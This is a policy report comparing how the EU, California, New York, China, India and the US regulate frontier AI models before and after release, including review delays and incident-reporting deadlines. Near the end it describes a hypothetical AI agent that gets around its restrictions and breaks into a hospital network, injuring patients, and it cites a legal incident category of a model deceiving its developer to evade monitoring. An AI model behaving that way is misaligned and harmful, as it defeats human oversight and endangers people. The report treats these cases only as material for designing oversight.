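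The proposed registry is less minimal than its principle suggests. European telecoms law now lets regulators require eight items when a company enters the market, nearly all about who the company is and what it plans to offer. McKernon and colleagues propose eleven categories, some of which require technical reports, partly because they want the registry to support monitoring, enforcement, new legislation and expertise within government. An official could use purposes this broad to justify nearly any request, which is how the telecoms application forms grew.

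Registration could also restrict market access more than the proposal intends. Business customers would have to verify that a model is registered before using it, so a developer could not sell to them without registering. Registration is a notification if the registry accepts submissions automatically, but if officials first check each one for completeness and fall behind, the developer is in practice waiting for a licence. A law creating such a registry should therefore specify that registration takes effect when the developer submits it.

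### What the EU requires at release

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must prepare technical documentation under Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's FAQ, it covers the model's architecture, training process, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must keep the documentation current but hands it over only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, requests it. The documentation is therefore used for verification, and providers must prepare it to comply with the Act, not to get a model admitted to the market.

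Providers must also publish a summary of the training content and give companies that build on the model the information they need to use it properly. Providers of certain open-source models without systemic risk do not have to prepare the file for the authorities or the information for other companies.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers that sign it will meet these duties. A separately published chapter of the code (European Commission, 2025) covers the general documentation. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other way. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. For models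 that were on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A signatory must first adopt a safety framework, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the office should have one about a week before release at the latest. The office needs the framework to verify what the developer does later. The framework must also include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its existing models has reached, which helps the office follow the field.

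The second document is the model report. Developers must prepare it before they place a model on the market, and it is far more detailed than a typical model card. Its contents fall into five groups:

1. *The model and its intended behaviour*, including how it was trained, which versions exist, which requests it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's request).
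2. *The reasons for going ahead*, with a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which the argument would fail, and an account of how the company decided.
3. *The evidence*, including all relevant test results, how the testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities, the risk with and without safeguards, and the security measures.
4. *Outside reports* by evaluators and security reviewers where confidentiality permits, or an explanation of why no outside evaluator took part.
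5. *Changes in the wider risk landscape*, such as a new training technique or a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read.

Besides summarizing its evaluations, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. Five samples may reveal that a test was badly designed, but they are too few to confirm a reported score. If a developer reports that a model failed 95% of the tasks in a cyber test, the chance that all five samples show failures is about 77% if the reported rate is correct, and still about 33% if the true rate is 80%. An official who wants to verify the score therefore has to request more samples.

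The fifth group is mainly for following the field, and so is a further duty to describe how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. ETO would have kept such questions out of the entry procedure. They do less damage here than the Belgian question about jobs did, because the developer does not need an answer from the office. The code also allows for information about future plans to change.

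The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. The developer may send it up to 15 business days late if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains only the second and fifth groups. If a developer released a model on Monday 9 November 2026, the full report could arrive as late as Monday 30 November. During those three weeks, the office would have the developer's argument that the model is safe, but might not have the test results and the description of the safeguards that the argument depends on.

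The exception allows the developer to delay only the delivery of the report, and it must still complete a full risk assessment before release. But an official who receives the evidence three weeks after release cannot use it to prevent harm during those weeks. The exception shows fairly clearly that the drafters designed the model report for verification rather than as an application for market access. It also has a practical justification, because developers often work on a model until shortly before release, and a report finished too early might describe a different version.

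The code has one stricter rule for deliberate later changes that undermine a model's earlier safety argument. The developer must complete a new assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. It then has five business days to send the office the confirmed update, and again does not have to wait for approval.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and sends most information to the public. Any frontier developer must publish a report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, or at the same time. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it became law, this basic report lists:

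- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- its languages and forms of output, such as text or images;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

This information is useful to customers but would hardly help a regulator decide whether a model is safe. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps they took to follow their safety framework. These summaries help with verification. The developers must also publish the framework, update it as needed at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

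A developer can include the whole report in its model card. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the law may therefore add little to what a careful developer already publishes. The statute sets no standard for the assessments. According to the committee, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Officials can therefore investigate later, though they first have to suspect that something is missing.

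The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* contrasts these public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. In California, researchers and journalists can read the release report on the first day, but it gives them only summaries. The EU's AI Office can see more detail, including test results and sample outputs, but outsiders see only what the developer chooses or is required to publish. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to submit the full report and publish a summary, much like the division of evidence proposed earlier.

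The published framework and release report under New York's amended RAISE Act largely follow California's. The main difference is the disclosure statement described earlier, which shows officials whom to question and hold responsible but contains nothing about the danger of a particular model.

### China's assessment and filing

China first required companies to notify regulators and later added a check before market entry, the reverse of what happened in European telecoms. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, announced in 2021, require companies to file information about algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to McKernon and colleagues, the filing includes the provider's name, the field of application and a self-assessment report. Companies must file within ten working days after the service starts. The authorities then have 30 working days to register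 a complete file or explain why they refused it.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, go further. A company that wants to offer the public in mainland China a generative service with such influence has to carry out a security assessment and complete a filing. In practice, the company submits its file to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before launch. The file includes:

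- an application form and a security self-assessment;
- the terms of service;
- the rules that staff followed when labelling training data;
- a list of blocked keywords;
- the questions the company used to test the model.

In 2024, a Chinese standards committee published technical requirements, later made a national standard, that specify many of the tests. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The last limit is sensible because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

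China's regime sets the clearest pass marks of those covered here, and a company can run most of the tests itself before it applies. But the tests largely concern prohibited political content, discrimination, privacy and similar problems in a model's answers. They are not designed to show whether a model could help an expert attack a power grid, or whether it would evade its developer's control. McKernon and colleagues describe the registry's main purpose as managing generative AI's influence on public opinion.

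The Interim Measures set no deadline for reviewing a generative service. The limit of 30 working days for an algorithm filing applies only if the file is complete, so officials can delay a decision by requesting more documents. Telecoms regulators in the 1990s could do the same when deciding whether to accept an application for review. A company that only builds on a model that has already passed review usually has a simpler registration.

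Regulators use this filing to decide whether to admit a service. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so the filing does not cover training, research or internal use. A developer can train a very capable model and use it in-house without filing under these rules. Keeping a model in-house also avoids most of the duties that other jurisdictions impose at market access.

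### The American testing agreements

Developers give the US federal government models to test rather than reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated their agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The centre tests mainly for abilities relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models.

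The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models from five major...* reports that developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Both matter for the quality of the evidence, because testers can measure what a model can do without its safeguards, and in a classified environment they can use secret knowledge about weapons or vulnerabilities that they could not safely share with a company.

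The agreements give the government stronger evidence about a model's abilities than California's release report does, but they are voluntary, and the centre had no permanent legal basis when it signed them. A developer could withdraw without breaking a statute. Testing also cannot show whether the company followed its own safety framework.

The results help the government follow the field and prepare for new threats, and they may lead a developer to add safeguards. The agreements do not give the centre power to refuse market access. The 30-day review in the June 2026 executive order puts more pressure on developers to wait, but it does not make the agreements a licence.

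### Which regimes are licences

The next table compares the main items by recipient, timing and purpose. It shows the rules as of late 2026, including New York's, which do not yet apply.

| Regime and item | Who receives it | When | Decision it serves | Must release wait for a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notification of training compute | Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | Verifying, by establishing which duties apply | No |
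| EU code: safety framework | AI Office | About a week before release at the latest | Verifying; partly following the field | No |
| EU: technical documentation | AI Office | On request | Verifying | No |
| EU code: model report | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Verifying; partly following the field | No |
| California: release report | Public | By release | Verifying; informing customers | No |
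| California: safety framework of large developers | Public | Continuously, with changes published within 30 days | Verifying | No |
| New York: disclosure statement of large developers | State | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Verifying, by establishing who is responsible | No, but it must be on file |
| New York: framework and release report | Public | Report due by release | Verifying | No |
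| China: security assessment and filing | Cyberspace Administration | Before a covered service opens to the public | Admitting | Yes |
| US agreements: access to unreleased models | CAISI | Before release, as agreed | Following the field; partly verifying | No legal duty |

Only China's regime effectively requires a licence. The Interim Measures call the procedure a filing, but a company with a covered service must complete it before launch, and officials can withhold the registration. ETO classifies procedures by whether the company needs explicit approval, whatever the law calls them.

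The EU requires developers to notify it of models with systemic risk, although the accompanying file under the code is much larger than anything a telecoms company must now submit. New York's disclosure statement is a notification about the developer. California's release report is closest to a general authorisation without notification, because the law sets the conditions and the developer publishes its report without asking the state for anything. The US agreements fall outside ETO's categories because a developer may lawfully enter the market without one.

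None of these regimes gives the same body both the evidence about severe danger and the power to refuse market access. The EU's AI Office and the American centre can learn whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but developers don't need approval from either to release it. The Chinese regulator can refuse a service, but its published tests mostly measure things other than these dangers.

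## How requirements before entry delay or restrict release

A developer in the European Union or California can release a model without waiting for a regulator to reply, but it must first complete certain tests and documents. In June 2026 the US government forced one company's models off the market and slowed another company's release, although no law required either to get approval. It is therefore hard to tell from a requirement's wording how much it will delay a release.

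### Where the time goes

A requirement before entry can hold up a release in six ways:

- *Preparing the file.* Staff have to run the required tests, write documents and perhaps hire outside assessors. They lose less time if they can do this during training than if the file has to describe the finished version.
- *Waiting in a queue.* A complete file may lie unread until officials have dealt with earlier ones.
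- *The decision period.* Officials need time to read the file, repeat some of the tests and make up their minds.
- *Further requests.* If officials ask for something else, the clock may stop or start again from zero. Chinese officials can prolong a filing in this way.
- *Unclear criteria.* A company that doesn't know what officials want may prepare too much, send the wrong documents or postpone its launch until it finds out.
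- *Fixed costs.* A small company may not be able to afford the file at all. Its product then never reaches the market, so it does not appear in any statistics on waiting times.

A legal deadline usually limits only the decision period. Suppose the law gives officials 30 days to decide after they open a developer's file. The developer spends 20 days preparing the file, which then waits 25 days to be opened. After 20 days of review, officials ask for another test, which takes the developer 10 days to run. The 30 days then start again, and officials use all of them. The model is released 105 days after it was ready, although officials met their deadline.

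Queues can grow surprisingly fast. If one team reviews one model at a time, takes exactly a month over each, and developers submit models at random times, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

*wait in months = u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))*

Here *u* is the share of the team's capacity in use. If developers submit six models a year, *u* is one half and the average wait is two weeks. If they submit 11, the average wait is five and a half months, even though the team could in theory handle 12. Developers often release models in clusters because they respond to their rivals, and this clustering makes the queue longer.

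The American testing centre has $10 million a year and could easily become a bottleneck. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, it has also lost staff. The centre dismissed a new director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

Fixed costs affect small companies most. The lightest audit described earlier costs $300,000 to $600,000. That is at most 0.06% of the budget for a $1 billion model, but 6 to 12% of the total funds of a start-up with $5 million. Laws that cover only frontier developers spare most start-ups this cost, but a newcomer trying to catch up with the largest developers would still have to pay it before it had many customers.

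Asking developers fewer questions would address only some of these causes. In ETO's survey, companies blamed unfinished rules and formalities more often than any information the regulator requested.

### A break-even test

Whether a delay is worth accepting depends on what the review is likely to prevent. In its simplest form, review before entry is worthwhile when

*p × r × H > t × V*

- *p* is the chance that the review catches a real flaw;
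- *H* is the harm the flaw would cause if nobody stopped it;
- *r* is the share of that harm that a later withdrawal could not prevent;
- *t* is the delay in months;
- *V* is the social value lost for each month of delay.

Without *r*, the test would overstate the benefit of early review by including harm that a regulator could also have stopped after release. The next table uses invented numbers to apply the test to the same model in two forms: as a hosted service, which the developer runs on its own computers, and as published weights.

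| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a flaw (*p*) | 2% | 2% |
| Harm (*H*) | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share that withdrawal cannot prevent (*r*) | 10% | 90% |
| Expected benefit of review (*p × r × H*) | $20 million | $180 million |
| Cost of one month's delay (*t × V*) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Longest delay worth accepting | 6 days | 55 days |

With these numbers, a month's review is worthwhile for published weights but not for the hosted model. The only difference is that the developer can switch off the hosted model when someone discovers a flaw. To justify a month's delay, a review would need a 10% chance of catching a flaw in the hosted model, but only about a 1.1% chance for the weights.

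*r* also depends on the kind of harm, and for a biological weapon it can be high even if the model is hosted. Suppose the harm would be $1 trillion and withdrawal could prevent half of it. Even a 0.1% chance of catching the flaw would then be worth $500 million, five times the cost of a month's delay. But nobody can measure a probability of 0.1% for an event of this kind, so for extreme harms the test mainly shows which guess the answer depends on.

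Longer reviews usually catch more flaws, but each extra week tends to add less, which a single value of *p* doesn't show. For example, the first two weeks might have a 1.5% chance of catching a flaw and the next two only another 0.5%. For the published weights, the first two weeks would be worth $135 million and the next two $45 million, while each two-week period would cost $50 million. The regulator should therefore stop after two weeks, even though the full month passes the test.

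The test also omits the cost of the review itself, the chance that officials hold back a harmless model, and harm from a model that its developer already uses in-house. If developers test more carefully because they expect a review, they remove flaws beforehand and officials catch few, so the test undervalues the review.

The social value *V* is particularly hard to estimate, and it differs from the developer's lost revenue. If customers can use a rival's similar model during a month's delay, society loses little. It loses more if the delayed model would have helped hospitals repair weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. The people who lose from a delay are often not the people the review protects, so a delay may still be unfair even if its total benefits exceed its losses.

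Finally, the test assumes that a model is released either to everyone or to no one. A preview gives selected partners some of the benefits early, while fewer people can misuse the model. This reduces what is lost by waiting, but someone has to choose the partners.

### What researchers have measured

No comparable measurements exist yet for AI releases, so the best evidence comes from telephones, medical devices and drugs.

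In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), the economist Jerry Hausman estimated what American consumers had lost because new telephone services arrived late. He used price and subscription data to estimate how much people would have paid for a service, then subtracted what they did pay. Regulators had kept local telephone companies from offering voice messaging for about ten years, and he estimated that the service benefited consumers by roughly $1.3 billion in 1994. He put the benefit of mobile telephones at about $25 billion to $50 billion a year, depending on his assumptions about demand.

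These figures suggest that *V* can be very large for a new kind of service. However, they measure the benefit after many people had subscribed. If the services had started earlier, they would probably have been more expensive and less popular at first. The delays Hausman studied also came mostly from long disputes over who could offer a service and use the frequencies, not from checking documents. They lasted years, whereas AI regulators are discussing delays of weeks.

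Regulation can also affect how many products companies attempt. James Prieger's *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services* (2002) examines a period when the US telecoms regulator temporarily relaxed its rules for the regional telephone companies. The companies introduced at least 60% more services than his model predicted for the stricter rules. They may have held some of these services back until the rules changed, and the count does not measure each service's value. Still, the result suggests that studying waiting times alone misses part of how regulation restricts release.

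Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) offers the best evidence on how unclear criteria delay release. Stern compared the first company to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to the US market with the companies that followed. Regulators took 7.2 months (34%) longer to approve the first company's device. By a rough estimate, the delay added up to at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

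Stern found that technical novelty had little to do with the first devices' longer approval times. Approval times fell meaningfully when the regulator published objective guidelines. Small companies were also less likely to introduce the first devices, which fits the idea that they find it harder to finance a long wait. Stern's result is a good argument for publishing the criteria for AI reviews early, since frontier developers will often be the first to show officials a new ability.

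Deadlines are another remedy for delay, but they can make reviews worse. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff also disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected some errors.

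A later study by Carpenter and other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), found the same general pattern. Approvals piled up just before deadlines, and those drugs later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Hurry may not explain the whole difference, because drugs with difficult evidence may take longer to review and end up close to a deadline. But a deadline that shortens *t* can plausibly also lower *p*, especially if the agency doesn't get more staff.

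In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Matthew Grennan and Robert Town came closest to testing the whole trade-off between earlier access and better knowledge of quality. They compared coronary stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open, in the EU and the United States. The EU required less clinical testing, so European doctors got stents earlier but knew less about their quality. Grennan and Town estimated how much doctors learned from trials and from use, then calculated the effects of different testing requirements. They found that the American requirement was close to the one that produced the greatest total benefit, that the EU would have gained from more testing before entry, and that better monitoring after entry could bring further gains.

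The stent study balances Hausman and Prieger by showing that stricter early testing can be worth the delay. But that result depends on a trial that predicts fairly well how a stent will perform in patients. Safety tests for AI are less reliable, so a month of testing would probably provide less information. A new model may also be out of date within months, while a stent stays useful for years.

### Executive Order 14409

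The United States tried a form of early review in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptionally strong hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified set of tests for cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic intelligence, decides on this basis whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework for developers, under which they can:

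1. ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days in the order come before selected partners receive a model, which normally happens before public release. Many accounts instead describe them as a review before public release. If the government used all 30 days and a two-week preview followed, the public would get the model after 44 days. The additional delay might be much shorter, though, because a developer could run its own tests during the 30 days.

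The length of the review was contested. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a May draft that would have allowed up to 90 days. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. The commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* notes that 90 days is longer than a product cycle in this industry.

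Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) therefore concludes that the order gives the government no veto and does not oblige developers to wait. Taking part in the voluntary review could still slow a release, because a developer has to reserve time for the tests, deal with any weaknesses that officials find and agree on the partners. Banks, hospitals and federal agencies may also come to prefer models that the government has tested, which would put commercial pressure on developers to take part.

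### Two interventions in June

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, said Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 and described the measure as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. The public lost access altogether, probably because an online service cannot easily check the nationality of every user. De Mooy, a policy consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

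Strictly speaking, this was a restriction after entry, since Fable was already on the market. It shows that the government could remove a hosted model quickly, but that doing so caused losses for others. De Mooy notes that customers who had built services on the models learned without warning that a government decision could cut off an essential supplier. The break-even test as written leaves out losses from withdrawal, so including them would weaken the case for relying on withdrawal after release.

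On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the *green light* for a broad launch.

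The public therefore waited roughly two weeks longer than the selected partners. This delay is very short compared with Hausman's ten years, but it came from an informal request, so OpenAI could not have planned for it from a published rule. At the time, the government had not published the procedures, standards or definitions for its framework, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) observed in July.

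### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported, based on conversations with people familiar with the framework, that it depends on voluntary cooperation by companies that want to be on good terms with the government. They also said it explicitly imposes no restrictions on open models after their release.

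Restricting an open model after its release would achieve little, so the government's best chance to prevent harm is to review the model beforehand. Yet Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the government had largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework. The large companies had read the rules, and a coalition from the left and right wanted them made public. If the framework is as important to a launch as its critics believe, being unable to read it adds to the disadvantage that newcomers already have from fixed costs.

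### The request to test before Britain

In September the US government also tried to control the order in which countries test a model. Koopman (2026) reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with allies. The official called this the policy for every new frontier model.

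A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had not given the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and said access was at first limited to American organisations. It was working with the government to widen access. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

If two testing bodies each need 30 days, testing takes 30 days when both receive the model at the same time and 60 when one has to wait for the other. A developer with a fixed launch date is likely to shorten or skip the later test. The regulator then loses an independent check, which is especially valuable when the country's own testing centre has few staff. The United States still has some reason to test first, because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in government systems is sensitive even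 in an ally's hands.

The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies had not yet commented.

### What has happened since October

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Democrats had pressed the White House to release it a week earlier, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

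The administration had meanwhile turned to the accord with six companies and a new task force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a step away from the June order, towards what Trump calls self-policing by companies. The task force must report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027.

Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, said on 12 October that developers must test products before release and that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done so. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he discussed independent audits and allowing officials to verify compliance. He also opposed a broad slowdown because rival countries would continue. It is unclear from his comments whether officials would verify anything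 before a release or only afterwards.

Congress may demand more answers. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They have not agreed on what a new law should require.

### Is it a licence?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now has the powers of a licensing authority without a statute, because it decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, treats the measures against Anthropic as an implicit threat. OpenAI had seen them two weeks earlier, so it could hardly regard the request about GPT-5.6 as optional.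 Conner wrote both this analysis and the list of open questions, so they are not independent sources.

*Trump signs executive order for AI testing* had reached the same conclusion from the order alone, predicting that every frontier laboratory would have to take part. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after release. It suggests that the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models mattered more than any danger from Fable. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it, and the models' hacking abilities were real.

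The government describes its approach as cooperation. The order disclaims licensing, and a White House spokeswoman called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said in October that the government should be informed of each step but not hold companies back, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports. Just Security notes that a mandatory permit would need a statute, which the order does not invoke, and expects courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose one.

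ETO's criterion was whether a company needs an explicit decision before it can start. Formally, an American developer does not. But OpenAI appears to have waited for one with GPT-5.6, so for those two weeks the arrangement worked much like an individual licence. It seems too early to say the same of every frontier release, because the framework's secrecy makes it hard to know whether developers also waited with later models.

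Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not use it to demand a decision within 30 days. A company that applies for a formal licence, by contrast, can read the conditions and challenge a refusal.

### The case for published criteria

De Mooy accepts that the government has good reasons to review models with advanced cyber abilities. But she objects to review without rules, and she asks five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

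| Question | What De Mooy proposes | What the order or reporting reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Public categories of ability and a standard of evidence | A classified threshold for cyber abilities, which the NSA director applies |
| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power | Up to 30 days of access, with no public rule on extensions |
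| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | About 100 organisations by early August, chosen by unpublished criteria |
| What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong? | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | No published procedure |
| What does the public learn? | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of restrictions | Officials have kept the framework secret |

The strongest objection to publishing more is that test questions have to stay hidden from developers, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. De Mooy answers with an example from export controls. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds above which a product needed review, but kept its assessment methods classified. A developer needs to know that a model will need review if it can, for example, break into a well-defended network without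 human help, but not which network the testers will use.

This argument is convincing for categories, deadlines and appeals, and Stern's results suggest that clear guidelines would also shorten reviews. The proposal for release by default is more debatable. It prevents officials from delaying a model by doing nothing. But if the testing centre falls behind, dangerous models would reach the market unexamined, and Carpenter's studies suggest that officials under time pressure may miss problems. Release by default seems reasonable for a hosted model, which the government can still restrict later. For published weights, letting officials extend the deadline once, with written reasons, would be safer.

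### India's permission requirement

India tried requiring government permission for some AI releases in 2024 and dropped the requirement after two weeks. In an advisory on 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India, and to label such models accordingly. It also asked them to report on their compliance within 15 days.

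The advisory did not define "under-tested" or "unreliable", although almost any language model sometimes gives wrong answers. It also set out no application procedure or deadline for a decision. After protests from technology companies and investors, a minister said the requirement was meant for large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, but the advisory contained no such exemption. Lawyers questioned whether an advisory could create a binding duty to seek permission.

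On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory and dropped the permission requirement. The original lasted only two weeks, which is too short to measure how much it delayed releases. But a start-up that read it on 2 March would still have had good reason to postpone a launch, because it could not tell whether it needed permission or how to apply. The replacement kept the duty to label unreliable models, which a company can fulfil without waiting for a reply.

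## What regulators require after release

Even a thorough review before release cannot cover facts that emerge only afterward. A developer can only estimate who will use its model and for what. Hospital staff, for example, may use a model sold as a writing assistant to sort patients in an emergency department. Attackers can spend months looking for weaknesses in a public model, much longer than the two weeks a red team may have had. The developer also keeps changing the model by training it further, connecting it to new tools or letting it use more computing power for each answer. Any of these changes can give it abilities that nobody tested before release.

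Rare failures of safeguards also tend to appear only when many people use a model. Suppose a filter lets through one harmful request in 100,000. If the developer tries 10,000 harmful requests before release, it has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If users then send a million such requests in the first month, the filter will let through about ten. The developer learns of these failures only if it monitors use, and the regulator usually learns of them only if the developer reports them.

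### Reports of serious incidents

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, sets fixed deadlines for these reports for developers that signed the code. The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model was a cause.

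| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

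A developer has longer to report a death than a break-in, probably because an attack can spread to other victims while officials wait, and the cause of a death may take longer to establish.

The initial report covers the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response and any recommendations for the authorities. The developer must later add an analysis of the root cause and any connected patterns from its monitoring. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

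California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises only four kinds:

- somebody gains access to the model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
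- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, which normally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

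If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's amended RAISE Act defines incidents similarly and requires developers to report them to the state within 72 hours.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose a maintenance company uses an AI agent built on a released frontier model. Without being told to attack anything, the agent gets around its restrictions, breaks into the network of a hospital in Rotterdam and switches off equipment, injuring two patients. The hospital calls the developer on Monday 1 March 2027, while the agent is still active, and the developer confirms the same day that its model caused the incident. The developer resolves the incident on 10 May. It has signed the EU code, and both state laws apply to it.

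| Due by | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | California: warning of an imminent risk | An appropriate police or public safety authority |
| 4 March | New York: incident report | The state |
| 6 March | EU: initial report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| 16 March | California: incident report | Office of Emergency Services |
| 3 April and 1 May | EU: updates | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
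| 9 July | EU: final report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

California's 24-hour rule applies because the agent could still injure someone else. For a Dutch hospital, the appropriate authority would presumably be Dutch, so California's own agency might not receive a report until 16 March, ten days after the AI Office does.

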